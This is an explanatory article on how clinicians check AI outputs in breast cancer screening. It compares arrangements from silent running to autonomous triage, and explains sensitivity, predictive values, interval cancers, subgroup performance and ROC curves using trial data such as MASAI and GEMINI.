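# Clinician review of AI diagnostic outputs in cancer care: measuring accuracy and deciding when checks can be reduced

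## Where AI enters cancer diagnosis and what clinicians check

Cancer diagnosis depends heavily on images, such as mammograms, photographs of skin lesions, microscope slides of tissue, and body scans. Traditionally, a trained person interpreted each one. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, trained on large collections of past images with known diagnoses, now assess many of the same kinds of images. In most services, a clinician still checks their output. This takes time, and clinicians are in short supply, so services have begun to ask how much checking they need.

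Breast screening is the easiest place to see the check at work, because the programmes are large and follow published rules.

### One mammogram, from image to result

In England, the screening programme offers women aged 50 to 70 a mammogram (a breast X-ray) once every three years. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. A person called a reader interprets the images and gives an opinion. In England, readers include radiologists (doctors who specialise in imaging), breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers. The national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year.

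The reader compares the new images with earlier ones, notes any symptom the woman mentioned at her appointment, and decides whether she needs further tests. In Norway, the reader scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found a median of 25 seconds per reading and a mean of 41 seconds, after excluding readings of more than ten minutes.

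A second reader then interprets the same examination. Double reading is mandatory in England and standard in most organised European programmes because a single reader misses some cancers. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,119,191 English screens that led to 9,656 cancer diagnoses. The first reader had missed 873 of those cancers, or 9%. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* gives a similar figure, 10%, as the usual gain from double reading.

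The two opinions are less independent than the term suggests. English reading software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, but centres may leave that option off. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests at her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the opinion made no difference. Second readers therefore seem more likely to recall a woman when they can see that the first reader wanted to. However, the comparison is observational, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid opinions, which the hiding cannot explain.

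When readers disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration or, in some programmes, consensus. Norway sends an examination to consensus if either radiologist scores it 2 or higher, which happened with 7.2% of examinations in 2024; 3.2% ended in recall. For every 1,000 women, the English figures from Cooper and colleagues work out to 53 whom the first reader wanted to recall, 50 whom the second wanted to recall, and 34 about whom they disagreed. After arbitration, 41 women went for further tests, and fewer than 9 had cancer. *Breast screening* points out that arbitration cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. It can spare healthy women a recall, but it can also dismiss a correct suspicion.

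A recalled woman has more imaging and, if doubt remains, a biopsy, in which a clinician takes a tissue sample for laboratory testing. Many recalled women never need a biopsy. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that 3,540 recalls from 99,013 Dutch screens led to 1,372 biopsies and 698 cancer diagnoses.

Women with a normal screening result receive it by letter. In the Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme, 99.0% had it within two weeks, according to the *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026). Nothing more happens until their next invitation unless a cancer becomes apparent first. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that around one in four breast cancers in the screened UK population are found between screens. These interval cancers provide much of the evidence a service gets that a normal result was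 wrong.

### What the AI supplies, and what there is to check

A second read is a clinician's check of a case that an AI system has already assessed. What the clinician does in that check depends on the AI's output.

The simplest AI output is a score. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists check the mammogram rather than the score itself, since no biopsy could show that a 4 should have been a 5. The dangerous error is a low score for a woman with cancer, because there is then no second radiologist to catch a cancer the first one misses.

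According to Lund University, the MASAI software also marked suspicious areas on the image. The clinician examines each marked area and decides whether it warrants a recall. The clinician also has the harder task of searching the rest of the breast as if there were no marks, because any cancer the software missed will be in an unmarked area.

The service turns an AI system's score into a label, normal or suspicious, by setting an operating threshold, which is the score at which a case changes category. An AI system that gives labels can replace one of the two readers. The remaining human reads the mammogram as before. If both readings are normal, no one reviews the mammogram again. If they differ, the case goes to arbitrators, who then check the AI's label. When the AI correctly flags a faint cancer that the human reader missed, the woman still goes home undiagnosed if the arbitrators accept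 the human's reading.

The last kind of output is a draft report. Drafts are of little use in breast screening, where the result is chosen from a short list (back to routine screening, further tests, repeat the images). They are more useful for CT and MRI scans, where the radiologist writes prose. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* lists report drafting among the areas where UK departments use AI least, and suggests it could be among the most useful. To check a draft properly, the radiologist has to compare each statement with the images and then look for findings the draft left out, which is almost the same as reading the scan from scratch.

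In all these cases the clinician may also have information that the software does not. Under English rules, the reader is responsible for judging any symptom the woman reported. An AI system that receives only the current images cannot take into account a lump she mentioned to the radiographer.

### Why services want fewer checks

Most checks find no cancer. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). With double reading, that is about 4.3 million readings, and about 99% are for women in whom screening finds no cancer.

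AI could help with the shortage of radiologists and might save money. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. It also forecasts that 22% of breast radiologists will retire. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a UK modelling study, estimated that replacing both human readers with AI would save about £26 million a year, against a programme budget of about £199 million, but urged caution about the figure.

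AI may save less staff time than these numbers imply. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI in some form, but nearly three-quarters of those that use it to help interpret images told the College that it had no effect on their workload. Hovda and colleagues examined how much radiologist time Norway would save by replacing one of the two readers of every screening mammogram with AI. Reading these mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at the breast centres, so halving it would free 4.5%, or 3.3 full-time posts nationwide.

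Recalls can quickly cancel that saving, because each one takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would require 4.6 more posts. On the same assumptions, the saving disappears once the recall rate reaches about 4.9%. An AI system that reduces the number of readings but recalls more healthy women can therefore increase radiologists' workload.

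### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 women, 700 have breast cancer at the time of their mammogram, including cancers that will be found only later. The prevalence, or share of women who have the disease, is 0.7%. The test identifies 80% of the women with cancer and correctly clears 98% of those without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
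| Test suspicious | 560 | 1,986 | 2,546 |
| Test normal | 140 | 97,314 | 97,454 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags. Here it flags 560 of 700, or 80%, and misses the other 140. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the test clears. Here it clears 97,314 of 99,300, or 98%, and the remaining 1,986 are false alarms.

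Both measures take as given whether the woman has cancer, but a clinician has only the result and needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The predictive values measure this. The positive predictive value is the share of suspicious results that turn out to be cancer (560 of 2,546, or 22%). The negative predictive value is the share of normal results that are correct (97,314 of 97,454, or 99.86%).

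These inputs are realistic. In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Raising the table's specificity from 98% to 98.5% reduces false alarms from 1,986 to about 1,490. NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025) reports 68,664 referrals for further tests in 2023–24 and 16,677 cancers, which gives a positive predictive value of 24%.

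A test's predictive values change with prevalence, so figures from one setting do not carry over to another with a different prevalence. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, this test's positive predictive value rises to 82% and its negative predictive value falls to 97.8%.

The negative predictive value is also the easiest of these numbers to misread. A program that ignored the image and called every woman normal would be correct for about 99,300 of 100,000 women. Its negative predictive value would be 99.3%, yet it would find no cancers. Its percentage of correct answers would also be higher than that of the test in the table, at 99.3% versus 97.9%. The baseline for judging a claim that an AI system's normal results are more than 99% reliable is therefore 99.3%.

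The number of missed cancers per 1,000 women classified as normal is harder to misread. It is 1.4 for the test in the table and 7 for the do-nothing program.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say an AI system "works" in cancer diagnosis may mean that the AI is accurate, that the AI and a clinician together are accurate, or that the clinician's check can be dropped because it adds little. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

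Many researchers have measured AI's accuracy by running it on old mammograms with known outcomes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* summarises these retrospective studies as showing that AI performs at least as well as specialists. A Danish study, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, lists reasons to doubt this literature: small samples, samples with a far higher share of cancers than real screening, and weak evidence of who truly had cancer. Even a flawless retrospective study would not show what happens when a radiologist sees the AI's result and acts on it or overrules it.

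*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which compared AI plus one or two radiologists with the usual two radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the 80.5% is the sensitivity of AI and radiologists together, not of AI alone. For the same reason, the trial cannot show how many cancers would have been missed without a radiologist.

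A check's contribution is the difference between the results with it and without it on the same cases. The Dutch study provides this comparison for a second human reader. The first radiologist alone would have found 616 cancers, with 2,312 false alarms. Adding the second brought the totals to 698 and 2,842, so the second reader contributed 82 more cancers and 530 more false alarms. Finding those 82 cancers was not necessarily a benefit in every case. Cooper and colleagues cite English evidence that cancers found only by the second reader tend to be smaller and of lower grade, and some of them might never have caused harm.

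The same subtraction works for a clinician who checks an AI system, but the result depends heavily on which cases the clinician sees. Suppose the test in the table is an AI system and a clinician reviews only its 2,546 suspicious results. If the clinician clears 1,000 of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 20 of the cancers, specificity rises from 98% to 99% and sensitivity drops from 80% to 77%. The clinician, however skilled, cannot catch any of the 140 cancers the system missed, because the review doesn't include those cases.

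Suppose the clinician instead reads the 97,454 results that the AI called normal. At the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds each, this would take about 1,100 hours. A perfect reader would find all 140 cancers, at about eight hours per cancer. A reader who found a quarter of them would spend about 32 hours per cancer found and would also raise some new false alarms. The actual time per cancer depends on how often clinicians spot cancers that the AI has called normal, which studies of the AI's accuracy alone cannot measure.

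## Ways of arranging clinician review

Under double reading, 1,000 mammograms take 2,000 readings, plus arbitration. A service can add AI to this process at several points. Its choice determines which AI errors a clinician can still correct, how much reading remains, and whether anyone can later measure how accurate the AI and the clinicians were. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) grouped 13 studies, with about 1.03 million screens, by the role the AI played. The table below divides the arrangements more finely and lists them roughly from the most human reading to the least, although an AI system that acts as an extra reader adds work.

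| Arrangement | When clinicians see the AI result | Who decides | AI errors clinicians can catch | Readings per 1,000 women | Accuracy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Never during care | Readers and arbitrators, as usual | None during care, which the AI does not affect | 2,000 | Independent AI and clinician results for every case |
| Independent opinion first | After recording their own opinion | The same readers, who may revise | Missed cancers and false alarms | 2,000, plus second looks | Unaided opinion, AI result and revised opinion for every case |
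| AI shown during reading | From the start | The same readers | Missed cancers and false alarms, if the AI does not sway the readers | 2,000, possibly faster | Aided opinion only |
| AI as an extra reader | After both readers finish | A panel, for AI alarms | Missed cancers and false alarms | 2,000, plus about 55 to 125 panel reviews | Independent first readings for every case |
| AI in place of the second reader | At arbitration | Arbitrators, when the reader and the AI disagree | Missed cancers that the one reader spots; false alarms | 1,000, plus arbitration | No second human opinion where the reader and the AI agree |
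| AI triage to one reader or two | Before or after the first reading | One or two readers | Missed cancers that the single reader spots; false alarms | About 1,100 to 1,350 | No second human opinion on low-risk cases |
| Autonomous triage with an audit sample | Only for cases they read | The AI for dismissed cases, clinicians for the rest | Missed cancers in the audit sample only; false alarms | About 1,000 if the AI dismisses half, plus the audit | Human opinion on dismissed cases in the sample only |

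### Silent running and blinded first opinions

In silent running, the software analyses every mammogram, but the service stores the results where readers cannot see them. Two readers still assess each mammogram as usual, and researchers later compare the stored results with the diagnoses. Because no one acts on the AI results, errors in them cannot harm patients, but a correct alert also cannot help a woman whose cancer both readers missed.

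Alternatively, the service can show clinicians the AI's result only after they have recorded their own opinion. The software locks that opinion, but clinicians may change their decision after seeing the result. If the AI missed a cancer, the clinician has already searched the images without seeing a reassuring score. If it raised a false alarm, the clinician can look again and dismiss it. Clinicians have to read every case in full and look again at those where they and the AI disagree.

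Both arrangements give unusually clean evidence because the AI and the clinicians assess the same cases without influencing each other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports such data from 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the output of Transpara, an AI system that scores examinations from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counted as an alarm. Screening found 115 breast cancers.

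| | AI alarm | No AI alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading found the cancer | 92 | 13 | 105 |
| Double reading missed the cancer | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

The AI added 10 cancers to the radiologists' total and missed 13 that they found. Both counts come from the same women, so differences between patient groups cannot explain them. One of the 13 missed cancers was in the left breast, but the software gave a score of 10 because of an area in the right breast. A service that stored only the score would have wrongly counted this case as a success.

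The unknown cell, which holds the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, is a more serious problem. These cancers can be found only with longer follow-up. Leaving them out makes sensitivity appear to be 89% for the AI and 91% for double reading. Lehnen and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 70% to 72% for the German programme in earlier years. If double reading found 71% of the cancers here, there were about 148 in all, and the 102 that the AI found would be 69% of them. The AI's true sensitivity could be somewhat higher, because the radiologists may have dismissed some of its correct alarms.

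Neither arrangement saves labour, because radiologists had to read all 15,356 mammograms for the service to know that it would have missed the 13 cancers by relying on the AI alone.

The extra effort makes it possible to test many arrangements on one set of cases, whereas a randomised trial can usually compare only one or two. In GEMINI, a 2023 evaluation in the NHS breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, an AI system called Mia analysed mammograms from 10,889 women. Two human readers, and a third when they disagreed, read the same mammograms without seeing Mia's results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) used the paired records to assess 17 workflows, all specified before data collection.

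Most of those 17 workflows exist only as calculations. The calculations assume that readers would give the same opinions if the AI took over part of the work, which silent running cannot test. Even the readers' unaided opinions may differ from those they give in ordinary practice. Double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during GEMINI, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that readers who knew about the evaluation may have read more carefully, although delayed screening after the pandemic could also explain the rise.

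In GEMINI, the software did not read 1,260 of the examinations sent to it, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use. An IT fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the software. Clinicians still have to read such cases in full, so a workload saving of 31% among eligible women would be about 28% across all women, even with no IT faults.

### AI shown during reading

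In this arrangement, the reader sees the AI's score or marks while interpreting the images and still makes the decision. In a double-reading service, both readers usually see them. The reader can correct the AI's false negatives and false positives if they search the unmarked areas properly and are willing to overrule a mark.

Showing AI results during reading doesn't reduce the number of readings, although each may take less time. In PRAIM, a large German study, the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds, according to Sossavi and colleagues. The effect on accuracy is less certain. Sossavi and colleagues pooled two studies of AI shown during reading and found that detection was 31% higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 10% fall to a 91% rise. More recent results also conflict. Allegretto reported in March 2026 that Ambinder and colleagues had found no significant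 change in detection or recall in an American service with one reader per mammogram. But Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a significant rise in detection among general radiologists, to about the level of breast specialists. An average over all readers could hide such a benefit.

Accuracy data are much less useful once a reader has seen the AI's result, because no one can recover the opinion the reader would have formed without it. If the reader and the AI agree on a cancer, the record doesn't show whether the reader would have found it alone. Nor does it show, when both miss a cancer, whether a low AI score led the reader to dismiss it.

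A comparison group can partly solve this problem. Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, told AuntMinnieEurope in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same AI on mammograms from the control group, whose radiologists worked without it. The team can then compare how radiologists with and without AI read examinations that the software scores similarly, which is in effect silent running done afterwards. This can show the AI's average effect on radiologists, but not how it changed the decision about any one woman.

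### AI as an extra reader

When AI is added as an extra reader, two human readers still assess each case without seeing the AI's result. A panel then examines any case the AI has flagged. The two readers can find cancers the AI misses, and the panel can dismiss the AI's false alarms.

In the live part of GEMINI, two or three senior readers re-examined mammograms that the AI had flagged after routine reading had ended in a decision not to recall. They saw the images with the suspicious areas outlined. Of the 1,345 women whose mammograms they reviewed, they recalled 55, and 11 of those had cancer. An arbitrator had decided against recalling four of the 11 during routine reading.

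The panel settled 63% of these reviews within 30 seconds. The most common reason for dismissing an alarm, given in 54% of the cases not recalled, was that the breast had not notably changed since an earlier mammogram. The panel spent roughly 12 hours in total, or two to three reader-hours per cancer found, assuming each review took the midpoint of its time band as reported by de Vries and colleagues. The recalls probably took more time. At the Norwegian estimate of one hour of radiologist time per recall, the 55 recalls would have taken five hours per cancer found.

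The German unit used the same principle but sent the AI's alarms to its ordinary consensus conference. The two studies compare as follows.

| | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Cancers found by double reading | 106 | 105 |
| Extra cases for the panel | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra recalls | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 10 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

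The gain is almost the same in both studies, at about one extra cancer for every ten that double reading found, but the German women had three times as many recalls per cancer. Differences in software, threshold or panel practice could explain this, but the studies cannot separate their effects.

The reliability of the evidence also depends on when clinicians saw the AI's result. In GEMINI, no one saw it until the routine decision was final, so it could not have affected the figures for double reading. In the German study, radiologists made the first readings without seeing the AI's output, but participants in the conference could see it. Without the AI, they might have decided differently on cases that a radiologist had raised, so the recall figures for double reading are less reliable than those for the first readings.

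Whether the extra cancers matter to the women depends on their type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Germany had features typical of slow-growing, hormone-sensitive tumours, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The AI missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, and the radiologists found all four. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be cautious about removing one of the radiologists.

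### AI in place of the second reader

In this arrangement, a human reader works without seeing the AI's result, the AI gives the second opinion, and only disagreements go to arbitration. The human reader can still catch a cancer that the AI missed, though the average German radiologist found only about 76% of the 115 cancers.

Lehnen and colleagues calculated that one average radiologist plus the AI would have found about 110 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists. In GEMINI, a second human reader checked the images only when the first reader and the AI disagreed. In the calculation with the strictest threshold, this reduced the workload by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but missed one cancer that routine reading had found.

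When AI replaces the second reader, clinicians do half as many initial readings, but arbitration can increase. Sossavi and colleagues report changes in arbitration ranging from a 21% fall in ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, to a 305% rise in an Australian simulation. They warn that this replacement "may simply displace labour to the arbitration room".

How far that is true depends on how many people arbitrate. The Australian rise in arbitration was 15 percentage points, or 150 extra arbitrations per 1,000 women, against 1,000 readings saved. At the GEMINI centre, an arbitration took about twice as long as an ordinary reading. The extra work therefore equals about 300 readings with one arbitrator, which leaves most of the saving, but about 900 with a panel of three, which leaves almost none of it. Skipping arbitration and recalling every woman whom either the reader or the AI flags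 is not a good alternative, because it raised the maximum possible recall rate from 13.4% to 25.5% in another German simulation.

Many of these estimates rely on old records, which don't show how an arbitrator would have judged an AI alarm on a mammogram that both human readers called normal. Those mammograms never went to arbitration. Some simulations use the second reader's original opinion instead. That opinion was "normal", so they assume the arbitrator would have rejected the alarm, and they don't count the AI's detection of cancers that both readers missed. GEMINI's live panel is better evidence because it reviewed such alarms, and it accepted 55 of them.

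Researchers can also ask clinicians to make new arbitration decisions on the old cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports a study of 50,000 women from two NHS centres in which 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, the AI and one reader were no worse than two readers in sensitivity and specificity, within a margin of 5%. But the arbitrating readers knew that their decisions would not affect patients, so they may have been more or less willing to recall women than in the clinic.

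Replacing the second reader with AI also stops the service from collecting the kind of evidence that supported the change. Every case still gets one independent human opinion, but the service can no longer count the cancers that a second human would have found among the cases that the first reader and the AI both passed as normal.

### AI triage to one reader or two

Under triage, a second reader checks only the cases where another opinion seems most useful. The MASAI trial used the AI's score to select these cases, as does routine screening in Denmark's Capital Region. De Vries and colleagues report that reading fell by 44% in MASAI and 33.5% in the Danish programme. A high score leads to more scrutiny but not automatically to recall. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* shows a Danish mammogram that received the top score because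 of calcified arteries. Two radiologists read it and sent the woman back to routine screening.

Triage can also come after the first reading. GEMINI tested a rule under which a second human reads the mammogram unless the first reader and the AI both classify it as normal. On the recorded cases, this cut the workload by 37% and lost none of the 106 cancers. Recalls fell by 12.2%, because second readers no longer raised false alarms about women whom the first reader and the AI had both cleared.

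GEMINI's main workflow combined this rule with the extra reader. Triage reduced the number of readings, and the panel used some of the readings saved to find more cancers. Overall, detection would rise by 10.4%, with almost the same number of recalls and up to 31% less reading. The 31% figure assumes that one clinician reviews each AI alarm. With two or three, as in the live evaluation that found the 11 extra cancers, the reduction in reading drops to 25% or 19%.

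The French screening programme suits triage after the first reading because a second radiologist re-reads only the mammograms that the first called normal or benign. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), a journal commentary, discusses a study by Tourasse and colleagues of AI as a "safety-net" reader for these cases. According to the study's registry entry on MedPath, the mammograms came from six centres and dated from 2015 to 2019, which left time for two years of follow-up.

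*AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* (Murphy) describes a study of 55,589 mammograms, of which the AI classified 76.6% as low risk. An additional 183 recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes these recalls to the AI, but the human second readers probably made them, since the AI could hardly have flagged a cancer in the group it had classified as low risk.

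On that interpretation, second readers read about 42,600 low-risk mammograms and found one cancer, then read about 13,000 others and found 11. At the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds per reading, they spent 485 hours finding the one cancer and about 13 hours finding each of the 11. This is a strong argument for moving the second reader's time to the cases the AI flags. These figures don't include cancers that the second readers also missed.

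A prospective French trial is testing a similar arrangement while keeping the usual second reading. The AI reads mammograms that the first radiologist called normal or benign, and in the AI pathway a radiologist sees only those the AI finds suspicious, according to Syfrah, another site that lists trials. The more suspicious result from the AI pathway and the usual second reading decides whether the woman returns for tests, according to MedPath. The AI therefore cannot prevent a recall, and the researchers obtain both results for every woman. However, at the rate in the earlier study, second readers would find only about one cancer among the trial's target of 5,000 women, so the trial can measure workload and recalls far better than missed cancers.

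### Autonomous triage with an audit sample

Under autonomous triage, the AI closes the cases it classifies as clearly normal, and no clinician looks at them. Clinicians read the rest, alone or in pairs. The Spanish AITIC study used this arrangement, with two clinicians reading every case the AI did not close.

In a double-reading service, having one person read every examination already uses half the readings, so only an arrangement that leaves some examinations without a human reader can save more than half. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. In that study, Moshina and colleagues calculated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a smaller Swedish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, automatically dismissing about half the examinations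 reduced the number of cancers found from 127 to 121.

In simulations of this kind, dismissing a case can lose a cancer that the original readers found but cannot add one they missed, so the best possible result is no loss. The simulations also provide little information about cancers that screening did not find unless the researchers follow the women up. Six of the 13 studies in the review counted only cancers found at screening.

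When clinicians read only the cases the AI has not dismissed, they can correct false alarms but cannot catch cancers among the dismissed cases. An audit sample sends some of the dismissed cases to clinicians, chosen at random with a known probability. If the service mixes them into the ordinary worklist without the AI's result, clinicians give independent opinions on this small set, as they do for every patient during silent running.

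Auditing a small sample of the AI's results measures its errors but prevents very few of them. Suppose the AI dismisses 50,000 mammograms, of which 25 show a cancer that a clinician would recognise. Auditing 5% of the dismissed mammograms would require 2,500 extra readings and find one or two of those cancers on average. The other women would learn of their cancers later. A larger sample would find more, but finding all 25 would require clinicians to read all 50,000.

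Some researchers think it is too early to leave cases unread by a radiologist. RSNA quotes a member of a Dutch team that studied a hybrid strategy, in which the AI decides only the cases where its certainty is high. She said of sending women home without a radiologist's reading, "We're not there yet", but thought that measuring the AI's uncertainty, together with quality control, could make it possible.

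## Accuracy measures and the records they require

Before a service lets AI dismiss mammograms without clinician review, it needs to know how many of the women whose mammograms would be dismissed have cancer, and how many of those cancers a clinician would have found. These two numbers can differ widely, and most published accuracy figures include neither.

### Cancers among dismissed cases

The cancer rate among dismissed cases is the number of cancers per 1,000 cases that the AI closes without a clinician's review. A service can estimate it in advance by running the AI on past cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screens that two radiologists had already read. They treated scores of 1 to 7 as low risk and counted interval cancers for two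 years after a negative screen.

| Screens scored 1 to 7 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of screens | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers that double reading found | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |
| All cancers per 1,000 screens | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| False alarms from double reading | 1,259 | 1,092 |

Although both versions have a negative predictive value of 99.9%, leaving these screens unread would have missed 32 radiologist-detected cancers with the older version and 10 with the newer one. The overall cancer rate fell much less, because radiologists had also missed most of the cancers in this group.

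The rate therefore overstates what a service loses by dropping the check. It is also easy to underestimate if follow-up is too short to include interval cancers. Without them, the rate for version 2.1 would be 0.12 per 1,000. The rate also doesn't show the total number of cancers, which depends on how many women the AI dismisses. At one cancer per 1,000, there would be 10 among 10,000 dismissed women and 80 among 80,000.

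### Detection, recall and interval cancers

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. In MASAI it was 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without. The rate counts an aggressive tumour the same as one that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the latter is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of MASAI's additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This finding is weak evidence on its own, because a tumour that grows too slowly to matter would also tend to be small and confined to the breast.

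A fall in interval cancers would be more convincing, because it would mean that screening had caught tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. The interval cancer rate in MASAI was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, found no proof that detecting cancers with AI improves health outcomes.

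Interval cancer rates are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists dense breast tissue, tumours that give few signs as they develop, and reader error among the causes, so even perfect reading would not bring the rate to zero. The rate also takes years to collect and depends on how long researchers follow the women. Interval cancers made up 21% of all cancers in the Norwegian data, with two years of follow-up, and 12% in a Swiss study with one year, so the difference doesn't show that the Swiss radiologists were better.

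The recall rate is available much sooner, but it measures the burden on women and clinics, not whether the service is recalling the right women. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) compared recall rates with and without AI in six studies and found changes ranging from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. They attribute the direction of the change to the threshold and the arbitration rules rather than to the software.

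The share of recalls that prove to be cancer is not enough on its own to measure accuracy, because a service can raise it by recalling only the obvious cases. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested AI on 2,257 examinations that had led to recall. Letting the AI clear the least suspicious lesions raised the share from 12.8% to 16.5%, but it also cut sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, which means it missed about 17 more of the 305 cancers.

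### Subgroups and tumour types

Any of these measures can be acceptable on average but poor for one group of women. The Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), applied one threshold to 22,673 mammograms from three makes of scanner. Its figures work out to 1.1 cancers per 1,000 unflagged cases overall, close to the Norwegian rate. The rate was 2.2 for Philips, 0.8 for Siemens and 0.5 for GE. The software gave Philips images much lower scores, so it flagged 5.0% of them, compared with 23.5% of Siemens images, and left 12 of the 33 screen-detected Philips cancers unflagged. Setting a separate threshold for each scanner reduced the number of unflagged Philips cancers from 12 to eight.

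Opposite effects in two groups can also cancel out. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 past NHS screens. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, while the first reader recommended recalling 5.5%. Among women attending for the first time, the AI would have recalled 7.1%, compared with the reader's 11.8%. All of the AI's excess recalls were among returning women, whose new images human readers can compare with earlier ones.

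Many subgroups contain too few cancers for firm conclusions about accuracy. The NHS data included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, of whom 21 had cancer. By the study's estimate, each subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the study's own detection rate of about eight per 1,000, finding that many cancers would take nearer 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Only seven of the 26 studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed reported results by breast density.

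Results by tumour type help show whether extra detection is worth having. In Norway, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% with the older version of Transpara to 93.5% with the newer one. But 51% of the invasive cancers of known grade that moved up to the top score were grade 1, the least aggressive, compared with 35% of all invasive screen-detected cancers. Six of the ten invasive cancers that dropped out of the top score were grade 3, the most aggressive. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the rise overstates the improvement for aggressive tumours.

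In the NHS study, the AI's advantage over the first reader was greater for "higher-risk" cancers (55% sensitivity against 44%) than for lower-risk ones (53% against 47%). But the higher-risk category includes every invasive cancer, even slow-growing ones, so the result doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

### The area under the ROC curve

Studies of AI often lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the AI gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

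The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an area of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the area, but every patient would fall below the usual 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, including those who almost certainly had cancer.

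The older version of Transpara had the same area under the curve as ADNEX, 0.91, when Larsen and colleagues counted both screen-detected and interval cancers. Among cases classified as low risk, however, 1.2 per 1,000 had cancer with Transpara, compared with 63 per 1,000 (20 of 316 patients) with ADNEX at the 10% threshold. This more than fiftyfold difference arose mainly because nearly half the patients in the ovarian study of ADNEX had cancer.

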